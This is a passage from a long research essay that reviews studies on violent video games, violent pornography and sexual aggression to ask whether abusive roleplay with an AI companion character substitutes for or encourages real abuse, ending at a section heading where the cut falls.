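Violent games don't seem to make players more aggressive. *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward, 2016) compared sales of the 30 best-selling games with American crime records from 2005 to 2011 and found no increase in crime, and possibly a decrease. *Violent Video Games and Real-World Violence* (Markey, Markey and French, 2015) found that homicides tended to fall in the months after the release of popular violent games, and that yearly game sales over three decades were unrelated to violent crime.

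The usual explanation for the falls is that young men who are at home playing aren't out drinking or fighting. Economists call this voluntary incapacitation, and the best evidence for it comes from films. Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna found in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009) that for each extra million people watching violent films in American cinemas, violent crime was 1.1% to 1.3% lower that evening. It fell further between midnight and six in the morning, after the audience had left. Dahl and DellaVigna think many viewers would otherwise have spent the evening drinking.

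This is a form of substitution, but the violence on screen may matter only because it attracts the men who watch or play. A film or game about football would keep the same men off the street if it interested them as much. The result gives a roleplay app no particular reason to offer abuse, unless the users most likely to hurt someone won't stay in for anything else.

Keeping players at home also protects only the people they don't live with. A man who spends the evening bullying Mara may have his wife in the next room. In *Is It Only a Game?* (2021), Agne Suziedelyte used the release dates of violent games to study their effect on American boys. She found no increase in violence toward other people, but parents reported that the boys destroyed things more often. Suziedelyte thinks the games may agitate boys who have nobody at hand to fight. If she is right, the low crime figures after a release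 partly depend on where people play.

Crime figures can also miss small effects, because most violent crime has nothing to do with any particular game. If a release made its buyers slightly more violent, the increase could be hidden by ordinary monthly variation. Averages also can't settle questions about very rare events. The Institute for Family Studies' *A new way to measure media violence* makes this point about mass shootings, and suggests comparing what the killers had played with what similar people in the general population play. Researchers could do the same for roleplay by asking men convicted of partner abuse about their use of companion apps, although it would be hard to tell whether the abuse or the roleplay came first.

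### How abusive roleplay differs from a violent game

Abusive roleplay can resemble the user's own life more closely than a violent game does. A player forgets a nameless pedestrian in *Grand Theft Auto* within seconds. Mara, a roleplay character, has been the user's wife for months. She remembers what he said last week, and he may have given her the habits of a woman he knows. The resemblance matters if the general aggression model is right that scripts come to mind most readily in situations like the ones where people practised them. Few players will ever be in a gunfight, but a man who berates Mara about a messy flat may come home to a messy flat that same evening.

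He also abuses her verbally, and we can learn little about verbal abuse from most of the game research. Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression* notes that critics had faulted earlier studies for measuring aggressive thoughts or language when hitting and pushing matter more in real life. Prescott and colleagues met that criticism by counting only physical aggression. This was sensible for games, but much partner abuse consists of insults, threats and constant criticism. If roleplay made a man more contemptuous of his girlfriend but he was never physically aggressive toward her, a study designed like Prescott's would record no effect.

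Games also have rules, and their characters resist. Enemies in a shooter fire back, and a player who attacks bystanders in *Grand Theft Auto* soon has the police after him. He often dies and has to start again. Mara, by contrast, apologises, and this difference could be important, because seeing the attacker punished in Bandura's film experiment made children less inclined to copy him.

The rules of a game also give players an excuse. A player in a war game has to shoot people to finish the level, so he needn't conclude anything about himself from having shot them. A companion app doesn't require cruelty, so a user who is cruel may come to see it as something he likes doing, which could make it more habit-forming. Because the cruelty is optional, it is also more likely that people who are already aggressive will be the ones who choose it. If surveys one day find that people who abuse characters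 are unusually aggressive, it will be even harder than with games to conclude that the app made them so.

Other differences could make the effect weaker in roleplay. Games can be fast, loud and frustrating, and several psychologists suspect that competition causes some of the aggression that others attribute to violent content. A user typing insults to an AI model isn't losing to anybody, so an effect that depends on a racing heart or on defeat would probably be weaker.

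The closest parallel to Mara in these studies may be a character in *The Sims 3*, the supposedly harmless game that Kühn's comparison group played for two months. Players run simulated households and can starve their characters, make them miserable or trap them in a room. Kühn and colleagues compared one game with another, so the trial can't show whether people who tormented their Sims ended up any different from people who looked after them.

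## Why researchers disagree about the violent game studies

Psychologists who accept much the same figures on violent games and aggression still draw opposite conclusions. They disagree about whether laboratory tasks measure aggression, whether journals published a fair sample of the results, whether something other than violent content explains the link, and how large an effect has to be before it matters. A psychologist can distrust all the laboratory work and still believe the long-term surveys, or accept every figure and think the effects are too small to worry about.

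### Noise blasts and hot sauce

The noise blasts in Bushman's punching bag experiments and in much of the research on games come from the competitive reaction time task. The participant sits at a computer and believes he is competing against another volunteer at a second one. Before each round, he chooses how loud a blast the other person will hear if they lose, and in many versions how long it will last. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* describes a typical set-up, with ten volumes from 65 to 105 decibels and ten durations from half a second to five seconds. When the letter X appears on the screen, he presses the space bar as fast as he can, and if he loses, he hears a blast himself.

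The opponent doesn't exist. The researcher programs the wins, the losses and the opponent's blasts in advance, often for 25 rounds, and treats louder and longer blasts from the participant as more aggressive.

After 25 rounds, the researcher has 50 settings for each participant and must turn them into a score. In *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) counted at least 13 ways researchers had done this. Some used only the first round, because the opponent hasn't yet provoked the participant. Others averaged the volumes, multiplied volume by the square root of duration, or counted how often participants chose the three loudest settings.

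Elson and colleagues then applied these methods to their own experiments. In one, 84 people played a version of the shooter *Unreal Tournament 3*. Half had a grenade launcher and saw gory deaths, while the other half had a toy gun that fired tennis balls. The grenade players chose the three loudest settings more often, which suggests that the violence made them more aggressive, but they also chose the three quietest settings more often, which suggests the opposite. Most of the other scores, including average volume, showed no reliable difference, so a researcher could have published any of these conclusions from the same data.

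This freedom makes false positives more likely. If violent games had no effect and the 13 scores were independent, a researcher who tried them all would have about a 49% chance of finding at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95¹³). The scores overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above the 5% that readers assume.

Bushman and Wayne Warburton defend the task in *The competitive reaction time task* (2019). They argue that its flexibility lets researchers test many hypotheses, that there is little evidence of misuse, and that researchers can increase confidence in their results by registering their plans in advance. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* gives them some support. It cites a review that counted more than 150 scoring methods, but reports that the choice of method only slightly changed how scores related to personality traits. That is reassuring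 about the task in general, but the effect of 15 minutes of play may be so small that a slight change in scoring determines whether it appears.

#### Whether a loud noise is an attack

Even if researchers all scored the noise blast test the same way, choosing a loud blast may not be aggression. *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms* (McCarthy and Elson, 2018) argues that a noise blast can meet the usual definition, but only as one of the mildest forms of aggression. Other critics think it doesn't meet the definition, because participants know no university would let them hurt anybody.

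The task also gives people almost no way to respond except by choosing a noise. Someone who has just been insulted might want to complain, ask for an apology or ignore the insult. One very loud blast could be a warning to stop. In two of their three experiments, Elson and colleagues found that the opponent's previous blast explained about a third of the variation in what participants chose next, so people were partly matching what their opponent had done.

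The best evidence for the task comes from versions with a standard procedure. *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm* reports two preregistered studies of a close relative of the task, with 177 and 167 participants. Scores rose when the researchers provoked participants, agreed with other laboratory measures, and were higher in people with aggressive personalities. Evidence that scores reflect behaviour outside the laboratory was mixed. Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues have since offered free software and a single scoring method in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*.

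The noise-blast task probably measures something related to aggression, but nobody can say how many slaps or insults at home a louder blast corresponds to. In *Future Directions in Aggression Research*, Hernandez Pena (2026) raises the same problem with questionnaires and laboratory tasks in general.

Some researchers use hot sauce instead of noise. They tell the participant that another volunteer dislikes spicy food, then ask him to pour the sauce that volunteer will have to eat. The amount he pours is his aggression score. Pouring the sauce is easier to see as nasty than setting off a noise, but the test only works if the participant believes the other volunteer will really eat it all.

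Story-completion tasks are further from behaviour. The participant reads, for example, that a driver has hit someone's car from behind, and lists what the car's owner might do, say or feel next. A player who has just finished a violent game may list more punches and threats. The list shows what comes to his mind, which is relevant to the general aggression model, but he hasn't harmed anyone.

McCarthy and Elson also consider tasks in which people stick pins into a doll that represents someone. They don't count this as aggression, because the participant doesn't intend to harm the person. By the same reasoning, researchers couldn't test whether abusive roleplay makes people aggressive by measuring whether they then abuse a second AI character.

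### The missing experiments

In their 2010 meta-analysis, Anderson and colleagues reported little sign of publication bias and said that better experiments found larger effects. Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed the data in 2017 and disputed both claims. They focused on experiments that measured aggressive behaviour just after play. The experiments that met Anderson's standards for good practice had an average *r* of 0.21, which is a *d* of about 0.43.

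Hilgard's team found that small experiments tended to report larger effects than big ones, a common warning sign of bias. Suspiciously many results were also barely statistically significant. If violent games had a solid effect, clearly significant results should have outnumbered barely significant ones. They didn't among the experiments rated best by Anderson's standards, which suggests either that there was no effect or that researchers had tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result. Almost every experiment with a null result had also failed to meet those standards, so the sorting itself may explain why the "better" experiments showed larger effects.

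How far the estimate should fall depends on the correction method. Trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical studies to balance a lopsided set of results, lowered the *r* only to 0.18. P-curve, which uses how far the significant results' p-values fell below the cutoff, gave 0.08. Hilgard's team concluded that the true figure was at most 0.15 and could be as low as 0.02.

The difference affects how many participants an experiment needs. If the *r* is 0.21, about 140 participants give an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test. If it is 0.08, the same chance requires about 960. Four in five of the supposedly best experiments had fewer than 140 participants.

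Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied with their own corrections in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*. They removed outliers, averaged the five most precise studies, and used a statistical model that assumed how likely journals were to publish null results. Many of the resulting estimates were close to the original. They accepted that selective publication had distorted the evidence but thought it had exaggerated the effect only modestly.

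Hilgard answered that trim-and-fill and averages of the most precise studies remove only part of the bias, and that the model could still overestimate the effect if the bias was severe. His case seems stronger for the short experiments, since p-curve and the many barely significant results support it. But every correction relies on assumptions about unpublished experiments, so the published data can't settle the question.

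His team accepted the surveys' finding that violent play and aggression are correlated, and said there were too few longitudinal studies to test for bias. Their criticism therefore does much more to weaken the claim that a single session makes people aggressive than the claim that years of play do. The claim about years of play is the important one for roleplay.

#### Publishing the plan first

A registered report guards against publication bias because the journal reviews the researchers' plan before they collect the data and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. Przybylski and Weinstein used this format for their survey of British teenagers, which found no link between violent games and aggression.

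Registering the study in advance didn't end the argument about it. According to *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression*, the survey measured both aggression and violent play badly and controlled for too much, which partly produced the null result. Registration doesn't fix a poor measure. But the critics chose the measures for their reanalysis after the original result was public, which registration is meant to prevent. Their reanalysis is a good reason to run a new survey with a better measure, but a weaker reason to believe that the old one really found an effect.

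A large experiment that many laboratories ran using the same plan would be more convincing. Hilgard and Douglas Gentile, a psychologist who considers media violence a risk factor, began preparing a registered replication after the 2017 exchange, but it doesn't seem to have led to a published result.

### What else could explain the link

Violent games often differ from the games researchers compare them with in speed, difficulty and competition as well as violence. Hilgard and his colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio* by modifying one shooter to make it more or less violent and easier or harder. They randomly assigned 275 male undergraduates to the versions, provoked them, and gave them a single way to be aggressive. Neither the violence nor the difficulty of the game affected how aggressive the students were.

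With about 137 men on each side of the comparison, a result of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.24 in *d*. Such a result would be hard to reconcile with the 0.43 in Anderson's best experiments but compatible with the p-curve estimate of 0.16.

In surveys, the obvious alternative explanation is sex. Boys play more violent games than girls and are also more physically aggressive, so the two would be correlated even if games did nothing. Suppose that being male correlates at 0.4 with violent play and at 0.2 with aggression. Sex alone would then produce a correlation of 0.08 (0.4 × 0.2) between play and aggression. If the correlation in the survey is 0.19, adjusting for sex reduces it to about 0.12:

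(0.19 − 0.08) / √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.2²)) ≈ 0.12

Those inputs are invented, but the adjustment works the same way with real ones. Family can have a similar effect, because parents who hit their children may also pay little attention to what the children play. Earlier aggression matters too, because a boy who likes fighting may choose games about it.

Critics such as Ferguson have long argued that the link between violent games and aggression shrinks towards zero once researchers account for background factors. The longitudinal evidence supports them only in part. In Prescott's analysis, which already adjusted for earlier aggression, adding the full set of background factors lowered the coefficient by only about a quarter. But researchers can't adjust for factors that no study recorded, and crude measures of family life remove only some of its influence.

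Researchers who think that games do harm reply that a study can also adjust for too much. If violent games made a boy more aggressive at 12, a study that adjusts for his aggression at 12 has removed that effect before measuring how he changes by 14. This objection is reasonable for some controls, but it doesn't apply to sex, because playing games doesn't change a child's sex.

Researchers disagree about the Czech survey partly because they disagree about how harm would appear in it. Zhaojun Teng and Bushman argued that the survey covered only the middle of a long process, so harm would appear as a lasting difference between heavy and light players rather than as a change in each child between surveys. Lacko and colleagues answered that older children, who had had more time to accumulate harm, should then have shown a stronger pattern than younger ones, but neither team found this age difference.

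Lacko and colleagues also object that Teng and Bushman treated the apparent falls in aggression after violent play as compatible with catharsis, an idea that supporters of the general aggression model have rejected for decades. If those supporters can accommodate a rise, a fall or no change in aggression, Lacko and colleagues argue, then no result could count against the model. The objection is fair for this exchange, although the model does make testable predictions in some settings, such as what should happen after people punch a bag.

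Researchers also disagreed about how to measure the violence in the games a child played. The Czech team scored each child by the most violent of up to three games. Under that rule, a child who plays two very violent games and one gentle one scores the same as a child who plays only a very violent one. An average would give the first child a lower score, although he sees at least as much violence. Researchers studying roleplay would face the same choice, because a user might have one vicious scene with Mara among fifty affectionate ones.

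### How small is too small

Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele, who work on statistical methods, argued in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games* (2019) that the rival meta-analyses agree more than the researchers who wrote them do. They looked at how the true effects vary from study to study as well as at the average. Suppose the average *r* is 0.06 and the true effects are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 88% of them are then above zero, but only about 21% are above 0.10 and almost none are above 0.20. A psychologist who says that games nearly always increase aggression and one who says that they hardly ever increase it much would then both be right.

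Mathur and VanderWeele found this sort of pattern in the real data. They concluded that violent games increase aggressive behaviour in the vast majority of settings and that the increase is almost always quite small.

Aaron Drummond and James Sauer, who also worked on the 2020 longitudinal meta-analysis, disagreed that the evidence was so uniform, partly because of concerns about publication bias. Mathur replied that a correction that allows for varied effects lowers the estimate from Anderson's data only to 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.16).

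The reanalysis is useful because it separates the direction of the effect from its size. But it can't show that games cause aggression, because many of the pooled studies are surveys. If most surveys fail to adjust properly for sex or family, most will find a positive correlation for that reason alone.

Researchers who agree that there is a small effect still have to judge whether it matters. Jay Hull, one of Prescott's co-authors, told Scientific American that the effect was "relatively small" but "not inconsequential". Drummond and colleagues did not choose the smallest effect they count as meaningful to suit their result, but it is still a judgement. Lacko and colleagues accuse Teng and Bushman of having no consistent minimum, saying that they called apparent reductions in aggression small but treated even smaller increases as meaningful.

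The two sides also read crime trends differently. In Scientific American's *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence*, Ferguson asks why Americans commit so little violent crime when they play so many violent games. The violent crime rate fell by 49% between 1993 and 2022. Bushman answers that it would have fallen further without the games. The national trend can't settle this because policing, drugs, the economy and much else changed over the same years, so the studies of game release dates are a better test.

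### Official statements and retractions

In 2013, more than 200 academics wrote to the American Psychological Association to object to its earlier public statements on media violence. Its 2015 resolution still linked violent games to aggression. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* describes two main objections to the resolution, that its wording implied the evidence was conclusive and that the meta-analysis behind it had technical faults.

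In 2020 the American Psychological Association revised its resolution on violent video games. It kept the claim of a small, reliable link to aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but added that there was too little evidence that games cause violence, and warned against blaming violent crimes on them. Ferguson and other critics thought even this overstated the evidence. Neither side thinks games explain mass shootings, but they still disagree on the fairly narrow question of whether the small link is real and whether games cause it.

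Retractions have made the argument more bitter. In 2012 Jodi Whitaker and Bushman reported that people who had played a violent shooting game with a pistol-shaped controller were better at hitting a mannequin in the head with a training pistol. Elson and Patrick Markey noticed irregularities in the data. The journal *Communication Research* retracted the paper in 2017, after an Ohio State University inquiry found that the original records were no longer available. The experiment measured marksmanship, so its retraction hardly affects the estimates for aggression.

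Journals have also retracted papers on violent media by Qian Zhang, a psychologist at Southwest University in China, after Hilgard pointed out inconsistent statistics in them. Those papers did concern aggression, and their large reported samples would have given them a lot of weight in a later meta-analysis. The main estimates don't depend on them. But Hilgard found the problems only by checking the numbers closely, and open data from the start would have made that much easier in both cases.

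### A study of roleplay that both sides could accept

The two camps now agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Both accept that the published experiments exaggerate the effect at least somewhat, that any average effect is small, and that other causes of aggression matter more. Bushman himself told Scientific American that provocation is probably the most important risk factor and that violent games are not. Both camps also recommend registering analyses in advance.

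Someone studying abusive roleplay could use this agreement from the start. Suppose researchers randomly assign adults to one of two arguments with Mara, both set in the same messy flat. One group belittles her until she apologises, and the other settles the argument civilly. If the second group only chatted about the weather, critics could say that any difference came from the argument rather than the cruelty. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2.

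Afterwards, each participant could comment on a short piece of work by a real person who has agreed to read whatever participants write. They could praise it, criticise it politely, sneer at it or leave the page blank, which are choices the noise task doesn't offer. Raters who don't know which scene a participant played would score the comments for contempt. The researchers would have to publish the scoring rule and the smallest difference they would consider important before the first participant arrives. Ideally, a researcher who expects an effect and one who doubts it would write that plan together, and a journal would accept it before anyone knew the result.

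This would test only the first hour. To study habits, researchers would have to follow people for months and find out how they treat someone they live with. A man's girlfriend would describe his behavior more reliably than he would, but a violent man might find out what she had said, so the researchers would first need a safe way to ask her.

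## Whether sexually violent material replaces abuse or encourages it

Much abusive roleplay is about a partner, and some of it is sexual, so research on violent pornography is closer to its subject than research on shooting games. The pornography research also includes direct tests of whether sex crime falls when pornography becomes easier to get, as it should if pornography substitutes for abuse.

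The studies below concern material that depicts adults, and their definitions of violence vary. *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men* (Dowling and Doherty, 2025) counts insults, humiliation and hair-pulling as well as apparent force, without separating out consensual domination. By that definition, a sexual scene in which a user belittles Mara would be violent even if he never threatened her.

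### What the pooled studies found

*A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries. People who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression, among both men and women and in both one-off and longitudinal surveys. The link was stronger for verbal than for physical sexual aggression, and violent content seemed to strengthen it. The verbal result matters for abusive roleplay because the user is practising aggression in words.

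Christopher Ferguson, the sceptic about violent games, and the criminologist Richard Hartley pooled more than 50 studies in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020). They found no link between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression. Violent pornography was weakly correlated with sexual aggression, but they couldn't tell whether the material influenced men or aggressive men chose it. Better-designed studies tended to find weaker links. According to Dowling and Doherty, correcting for publication bias brought the estimate for violent material just below the minimum Ferguson and Hartley had set for practical importance.

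The meta-analysis suggests that any link between pornography and sexual violence is weak, is limited to violent material and may not be causal. The university's announcement, *Stetson Researcher Says Porn Does Not Cause Violent Sex Crimes* (2020), went further and reported no connection.

Experiments on pornography, like those on games, measure mild stand-ins for violence, such as electric shocks, other unpleasant treatment of a woman in the laboratory, or answers to questionnaires. *Adding fuel to the fire?* (Malamuth, 2018) describes a 1995 meta-analysis of 33 such experiments with 2,040 participants, which found that pictures of nudity alone reduced aggression, while depictions of sex increased it, whether or not they were violent. Ferguson and Hartley's later analysis found small increases that were not statistically significant. Even a reliable increase would apply only to the minutes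 after a single viewing, and some of the early experiments found it only in people the researchers had provoked.

Dowling and Doherty's survey shows how much selection can matter. In 2023, they asked 1,915 heterosexual Australian men aged 20 to 45 what they had watched more than a year earlier and whether they had committed sexual violence in the past year. Sexual violence ranged from sex without consent to repeatedly asking out someone who had said no, and 12.7% of the men reported at least one such act. The adjusted figures below account for earlier sexual violence, self-control, abusive friends and relatives, and other background factors.

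| What men had watched more than a year earlier | Sexual violence in the past year | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No pornography | 10.1% | 12.4% |
| Any pornography | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| No violent pornography | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| Violent pornography | 19.1% | 13.8% |

Men who had watched violent pornography were more than twice as likely to report sexual violence as men who had not, but after adjustment the gap was 1.6 percentage points and could have been chance. The adjusted probability of reporting sexual violence did rise with how often men watched violent pornography, by an average of 1.3 percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale from never to several times a day. How often they watched pornography in general was not reliably associated with reporting sexual violence.

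As with the surveys of gamers, the adjustment may have removed too much if violent pornography contributed to the earlier offences, or too little if the survey missed other causes. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only 2.2% of the invitations to one of the two survey panels led to a completed questionnaire.

### The confluence model

Neil Malamuth, a psychologist at UCLA, thinks these averages combine a large group of men whom pornography hardly affects with a small group whom it makes more dangerous. His confluence model of sexual aggression, which he has developed since 1986, starts from two traits. Men high in hostile masculinity are easily wounded, distrustful and hostile toward women, and they take sexual pleasure in controlling them. Impersonal sexuality is a preference for sex without emotional attachment. Each trait raises the risk of sexual aggression, and together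 they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Pornography is a secondary factor in Malamuth's model. He expects heavy use to increase aggression in men who are already at high risk and to make little or no difference to other men. He also expects high-risk men to seek out violent material, and the material to then strengthen the tendencies that led them to it.

His best-known evidence comes from a survey of 1,713 men in American higher education, published in 2000. He and his colleagues classed 218 of them as high-risk based on their other answers. Of these, 27 said they used pornography very frequently. Almost all of the 27 admitted to rape, and they averaged more than 8 on a ten-point scale of sexual aggression. High-risk men who seldom used pornography averaged about 2.5.

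That is a huge difference, but it is based on 27 men. High-risk men who used pornography "somewhat frequently" also averaged about 2.5, no more than those who seldom used it. If pornography steadily added to the risk, the middle group should have scored higher than the light users. Malamuth suggests that pornography may push some men past a tipping point, which would fit a sudden jump. But the most aggressive men in the high-risk group may have used the most pornography, which would produce the same jump.

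Studies have not consistently found this pattern. Dowling and Doherty list ten studies of whether the link between pornography and sexual aggression is stronger in men with these traits. Five found that it was, four found no difference, and one found the reverse. One of the supporting studies, *Predicting sexual aggression* (2007), by Vega and Malamuth, sampled just over 100 men. Three later surveys of young men in the United States and Canada reproduced the pattern when they measured the use of nine particular magazines, but not when they measured the use of all kinds of pornography, including online. There is no obvious reason why a magazine would be more dangerous than a website, so perhaps men who still bought magazines differed from other men in some way the surveys missed.

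In *Testing the Confluence Model*, Kohut, Landripet and Štulhofer (2020) tried to establish whether pornography use or sexual aggression came first. They surveyed two groups of male secondary-school students in Croatia, 936 in Zagreb and 743 in Rijeka, about every five months. Students who were hostile toward women were more likely to report sexual aggression later. Pornography use did not predict later aggression, even among students with traits associated with it.

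This is evidence against the model, because it deals with timing better than a one-off survey. But the participants were adolescents, and its questions covered pornography in general. It also lost many participants. In each survey, 3% to 8% of those who answered reported sexual aggression, and the estimate rose to between 9% and 11% once the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. The result therefore depends a good deal on answers estimated for students who didn't respond.

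Dowling and Doherty also asked respondents about earlier offences, which allows another test. Among men with no history of sexual violence, each step up the scale for violent pornography was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the probability of recent violence. Among men with such a history, the rise was 2.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 4.9. The difference is in the direction Malamuth predicts, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm it.

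The evidence that a high-risk group exists is much stronger than the evidence that pornography makes its members more sexually aggressive. Hostility toward women predicts sexual aggression in most of this research, including the Croatian study that found no effect of pornography.

#### Fantasies and bad moods

Research on sexual fantasy is relevant to roleplay because a roleplayer writes his own fantasy rather than watching someone else's. In a 1981 experiment, Malamuth found that men exposed to depictions of non-consent later wrote more violent sexual fantasies, an effect he links to men already inclined toward aggression. *Links between Aggressive Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Coercion* describes a revised confluence model, developed with men convicted of sexual offences, in which a man's background and personality lead to coercion mainly through such fantasies.

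If that model is right, a chatbot that helps a hostile man develop his fantasies night after night could be riskier than a film. But the fantasies could also be a symptom of his hostility. A man who wants to hurt women will probably imagine hurting them, and stopping him from writing the fantasies down might not change what he wants.

This literature also offers little support for the idea that pornography provides a protective outlet for bad moods. Saqib and Davidson (2023), in *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression*, surveyed 412 men and found that those who used pornography to cope with negative emotions reported more sexual aggression, independent of the model's two main traits. If this coping kept men from offending, one might expect them to report less. However, men who handle their moods badly may both use more pornography and treat people worse, so the survey doesn't show that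 the coping caused the aggression.

### When pornography became easier to get

The main evidence for substitution comes from countries that legalised pornography. Dowling and Doherty review studies of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, Japan, Hong Kong and the Czech Republic. Recorded sex crime fell or stayed level as pornography spread, although the falls weren't always statistically significant. The United States was an exception in the earliest of these studies, but not in a later one.

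The Czech case is striking because pornography became available so abruptly. The communist government banned even pictures of nudes. The ban ended when the regime fell in late 1989, and by 1995 the largest publisher was selling more than four million pornographic magazines a year. Reported rapes rose briefly and then returned to their earlier level of roughly 500 to 750 a year, while robbery and non-sexual murder increased sharply. Lesser sex offences such as indecent exposure and peeping became less common.

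These figures make it very unlikely that legal pornography caused a large wave of rape, but they are weaker evidence that it prevented any. Reported rapes didn't fall below their old level, so the case for substitution depends on assuming that they would otherwise have risen along with robbery. They might have, but robbery responds to poverty and new wealth in ways that rape may not. However, Czech police began training officers to deal with victims, and from 2000 the law counted more acts as rape. Both changes should have increased recorded cases, which could hide a real fall.

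Even a clear national fall in rape wouldn't show that pornography was responsible. Countries that legalise pornography often improve sex education, equality for women and the policing of sexual offences at around the same time. The figures also don't show which men watched the material. Rape could fall because most men became less violent for unrelated reasons, even if a few heavy users became more violent.

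Malamuth extrapolated from the 27 men in his survey that pornography might raise sexual assault by about 1% if nothing else changed. In the Czech Republic, that would have been five to eight extra reported rapes a year, far less than the ordinary variation from one year to the next. National trends can therefore be evidence against a large effect, but they can't show whether there is a small, concentrated one, as the confluence model predicts.

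The internet reached some places earlier than others, which has helped economists study whether pornography affects rates of sexual crime. The economist Todd Kendall found that reported rape in the United States fell as internet access grew, while other crimes did not. He concluded that pornography was a substitute for rape. In *Broadband Internet: An Information Superhighway to Sex Crime?* (2013), Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues found that reported sex crimes in Norway instead increased as broadband spread. They thought pornography was a plausible reason.

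One problem is that the internet brings much more than pornography. It keeps some men at home, as violent films and games seem to, and it helps others meet potential victims. It can also make crimes easier to report. A new companion app would change fewer things at once, so its gradual release across regions might make a better natural experiment. But an app used by 2% of men would have to change their behaviour enormously for the effect to show up in police figures.

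The evidence on the men most likely to offend counts against substitution but is inconclusive. In Malamuth's survey, the high-risk men who used the most pornography were by far the most aggressive. If pornography were a strong enough substitute for aggression, they should have been less aggressive than high-risk men who seldom used it. But one survey can't rule out that these men had the strongest impulses to begin with and would have been even more aggressive without it.

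### Playing the abuser and playing the victim

Several experiments have tested whether games change attitudes toward sexual violence. They usually measure acceptance of rape myths, which are false beliefs that excuse rapists or blame their victims, such as the belief that a woman who dresses provocatively is asking for it. In 2012, Beck, Boys and colleagues reported that a game showing the sexual exploitation of women and violence against them raised rape-myth acceptance in men but not in women.

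A player's attitudes can shift even when he or she doesn't play the aggressor. In a 2013 experiment, Fox, Bailenson and Tricase gave 86 women virtual bodies that were either sexualised or not, with either their own face or a stranger's. Women who saw their own face, particularly on a sexualised body, accepted rape myths more. How closely a user identifies with his role might therefore partly determine how it affects him. If so, a man who plays himself as Mara's husband should be at more risk than one who plays a medieval tyrant.

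These were immediate changes in questionnaire answers, and participants can often guess what such questions are for. The two-month trial of *Grand Theft Auto V* found no lasting change in sexist attitudes, although it was too small to rule out a modest one.

Putting an abuser in the victim's place might do some good. In *Offenders become the victim in virtual reality*, Seinfeld, Arroyo-Palacios and colleagues (2018) recruited 20 men whom Spanish courts had convicted of aggression against a woman, and 19 men with no history of domestic violence. In a headset, each man saw himself in a mirror with a woman's body, which moved when he did. After he had a few minutes to get used to it, a virtual man entered the room. For a little over three minutes, the virtual man insulted the participant, mocked his dependence on him for money, knocked a telephone to the floor and came closer and closer. If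 the participant looked away, the virtual man could order him to look back.

Before and after the scene, participants saw each face for a tenth of a second and said which emotion it showed. The offenders were at first worse than the other men at recognising fear in women's faces, and more likely to mistake fear for happiness. After the scene, their recognition of women's fear had improved more than the other men's, with a probability of 99% according to the researchers' statistical model.

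The study had no comparison group of offenders who did something neutral in the headset, so the offenders may have improved because they had more room to, or because they were taking the test a second time. Seinfeld and colleagues didn't measure how the men treated women afterwards, and they say the critical studies will be those that look at reoffending. They also found that the offenders tended to flatter themselves, so the researchers disregarded the men's reports of their own empathy. Studies that ask users whether abusive roleplay has changed them will probably have a similar problem.

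*Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence* explains why researchers turned to headsets. Many programmes for violent men already use films, victims' testimony and roleplay to teach empathy, but these methods depend on the man being willing and able to imagine the woman's position, and courts have often ordered him to attend. A text roleplay in which the user plays Mara has the same weakness, because he can type her lines without imagining how she feels.

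The men's mistake about fear also suggests a worry about compliant characters like Mara. If a man tends to read frightened women as happy, Mara doesn't correct him when she thanks him for staying. The experiment put men only in the victim's role, so it did not test whether such replies make the mistake more common.

### If the risk lies in a few users

If Malamuth is right that the danger is concentrated in a small group, researchers would have to recruit enough high-risk men to study them separately, because a random sample of 1,000 men might include only about 16 like the 27 high-risk men in his survey.

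A model would have trouble identifying these high-risk users. It could notice if a man said outside the story that he had hit his girlfriend. But a man playing a cruel husband will express hostility toward women whether or not he feels it. If a model flagged 80% of high-risk users and 10% of everyone else, then among 1,000 users, 16 of them at high risk, it would flag about 13 high-risk users and 98 others. Nearly nine in ten of the users it flagged would not be at high risk, and no model has been shown here to do even that well.

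If the model can't tell users apart, any rule about abusive scenes has to apply to everyone. Refusing all users would take the scenes away from about 984 people to keep them from 16 high-risk men. That could be justified if it prevented even one rape. But it would prevent nothing if those men had only chosen the material because they were already violent, and it would do harm if the scenes were keeping some of them from offending. A measure that has little effect on ordinary users, such as changing how a character responds, can be justified with less certainty about the high-risk group than a ban can.

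Men in treatment for partner violence would be the most informative group to study, because therapists already know their histories and can watch for new offences. Researchers could randomly assign some men to sessions where they play the victim and others to the usual exercises, then compare reoffending over the next two years. Assigning such men to abuse a compliant character would be much harder to justify, so the most direct test of whether simulated abuse replaces real abuse may never take place.

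## Whether treatment of machines carries over to people

Since 2024, several teams have tested carry-over directly by having people interact with a machine and then watching how they treat a person. These experiments come closer to roleplay than research on games or pornography does, because the machine usually responds to the user. But most of them varied what people thought they were interacting with or how the machine behaved, and none told participants to abuse a character.

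### Working with an AI and then judging a person

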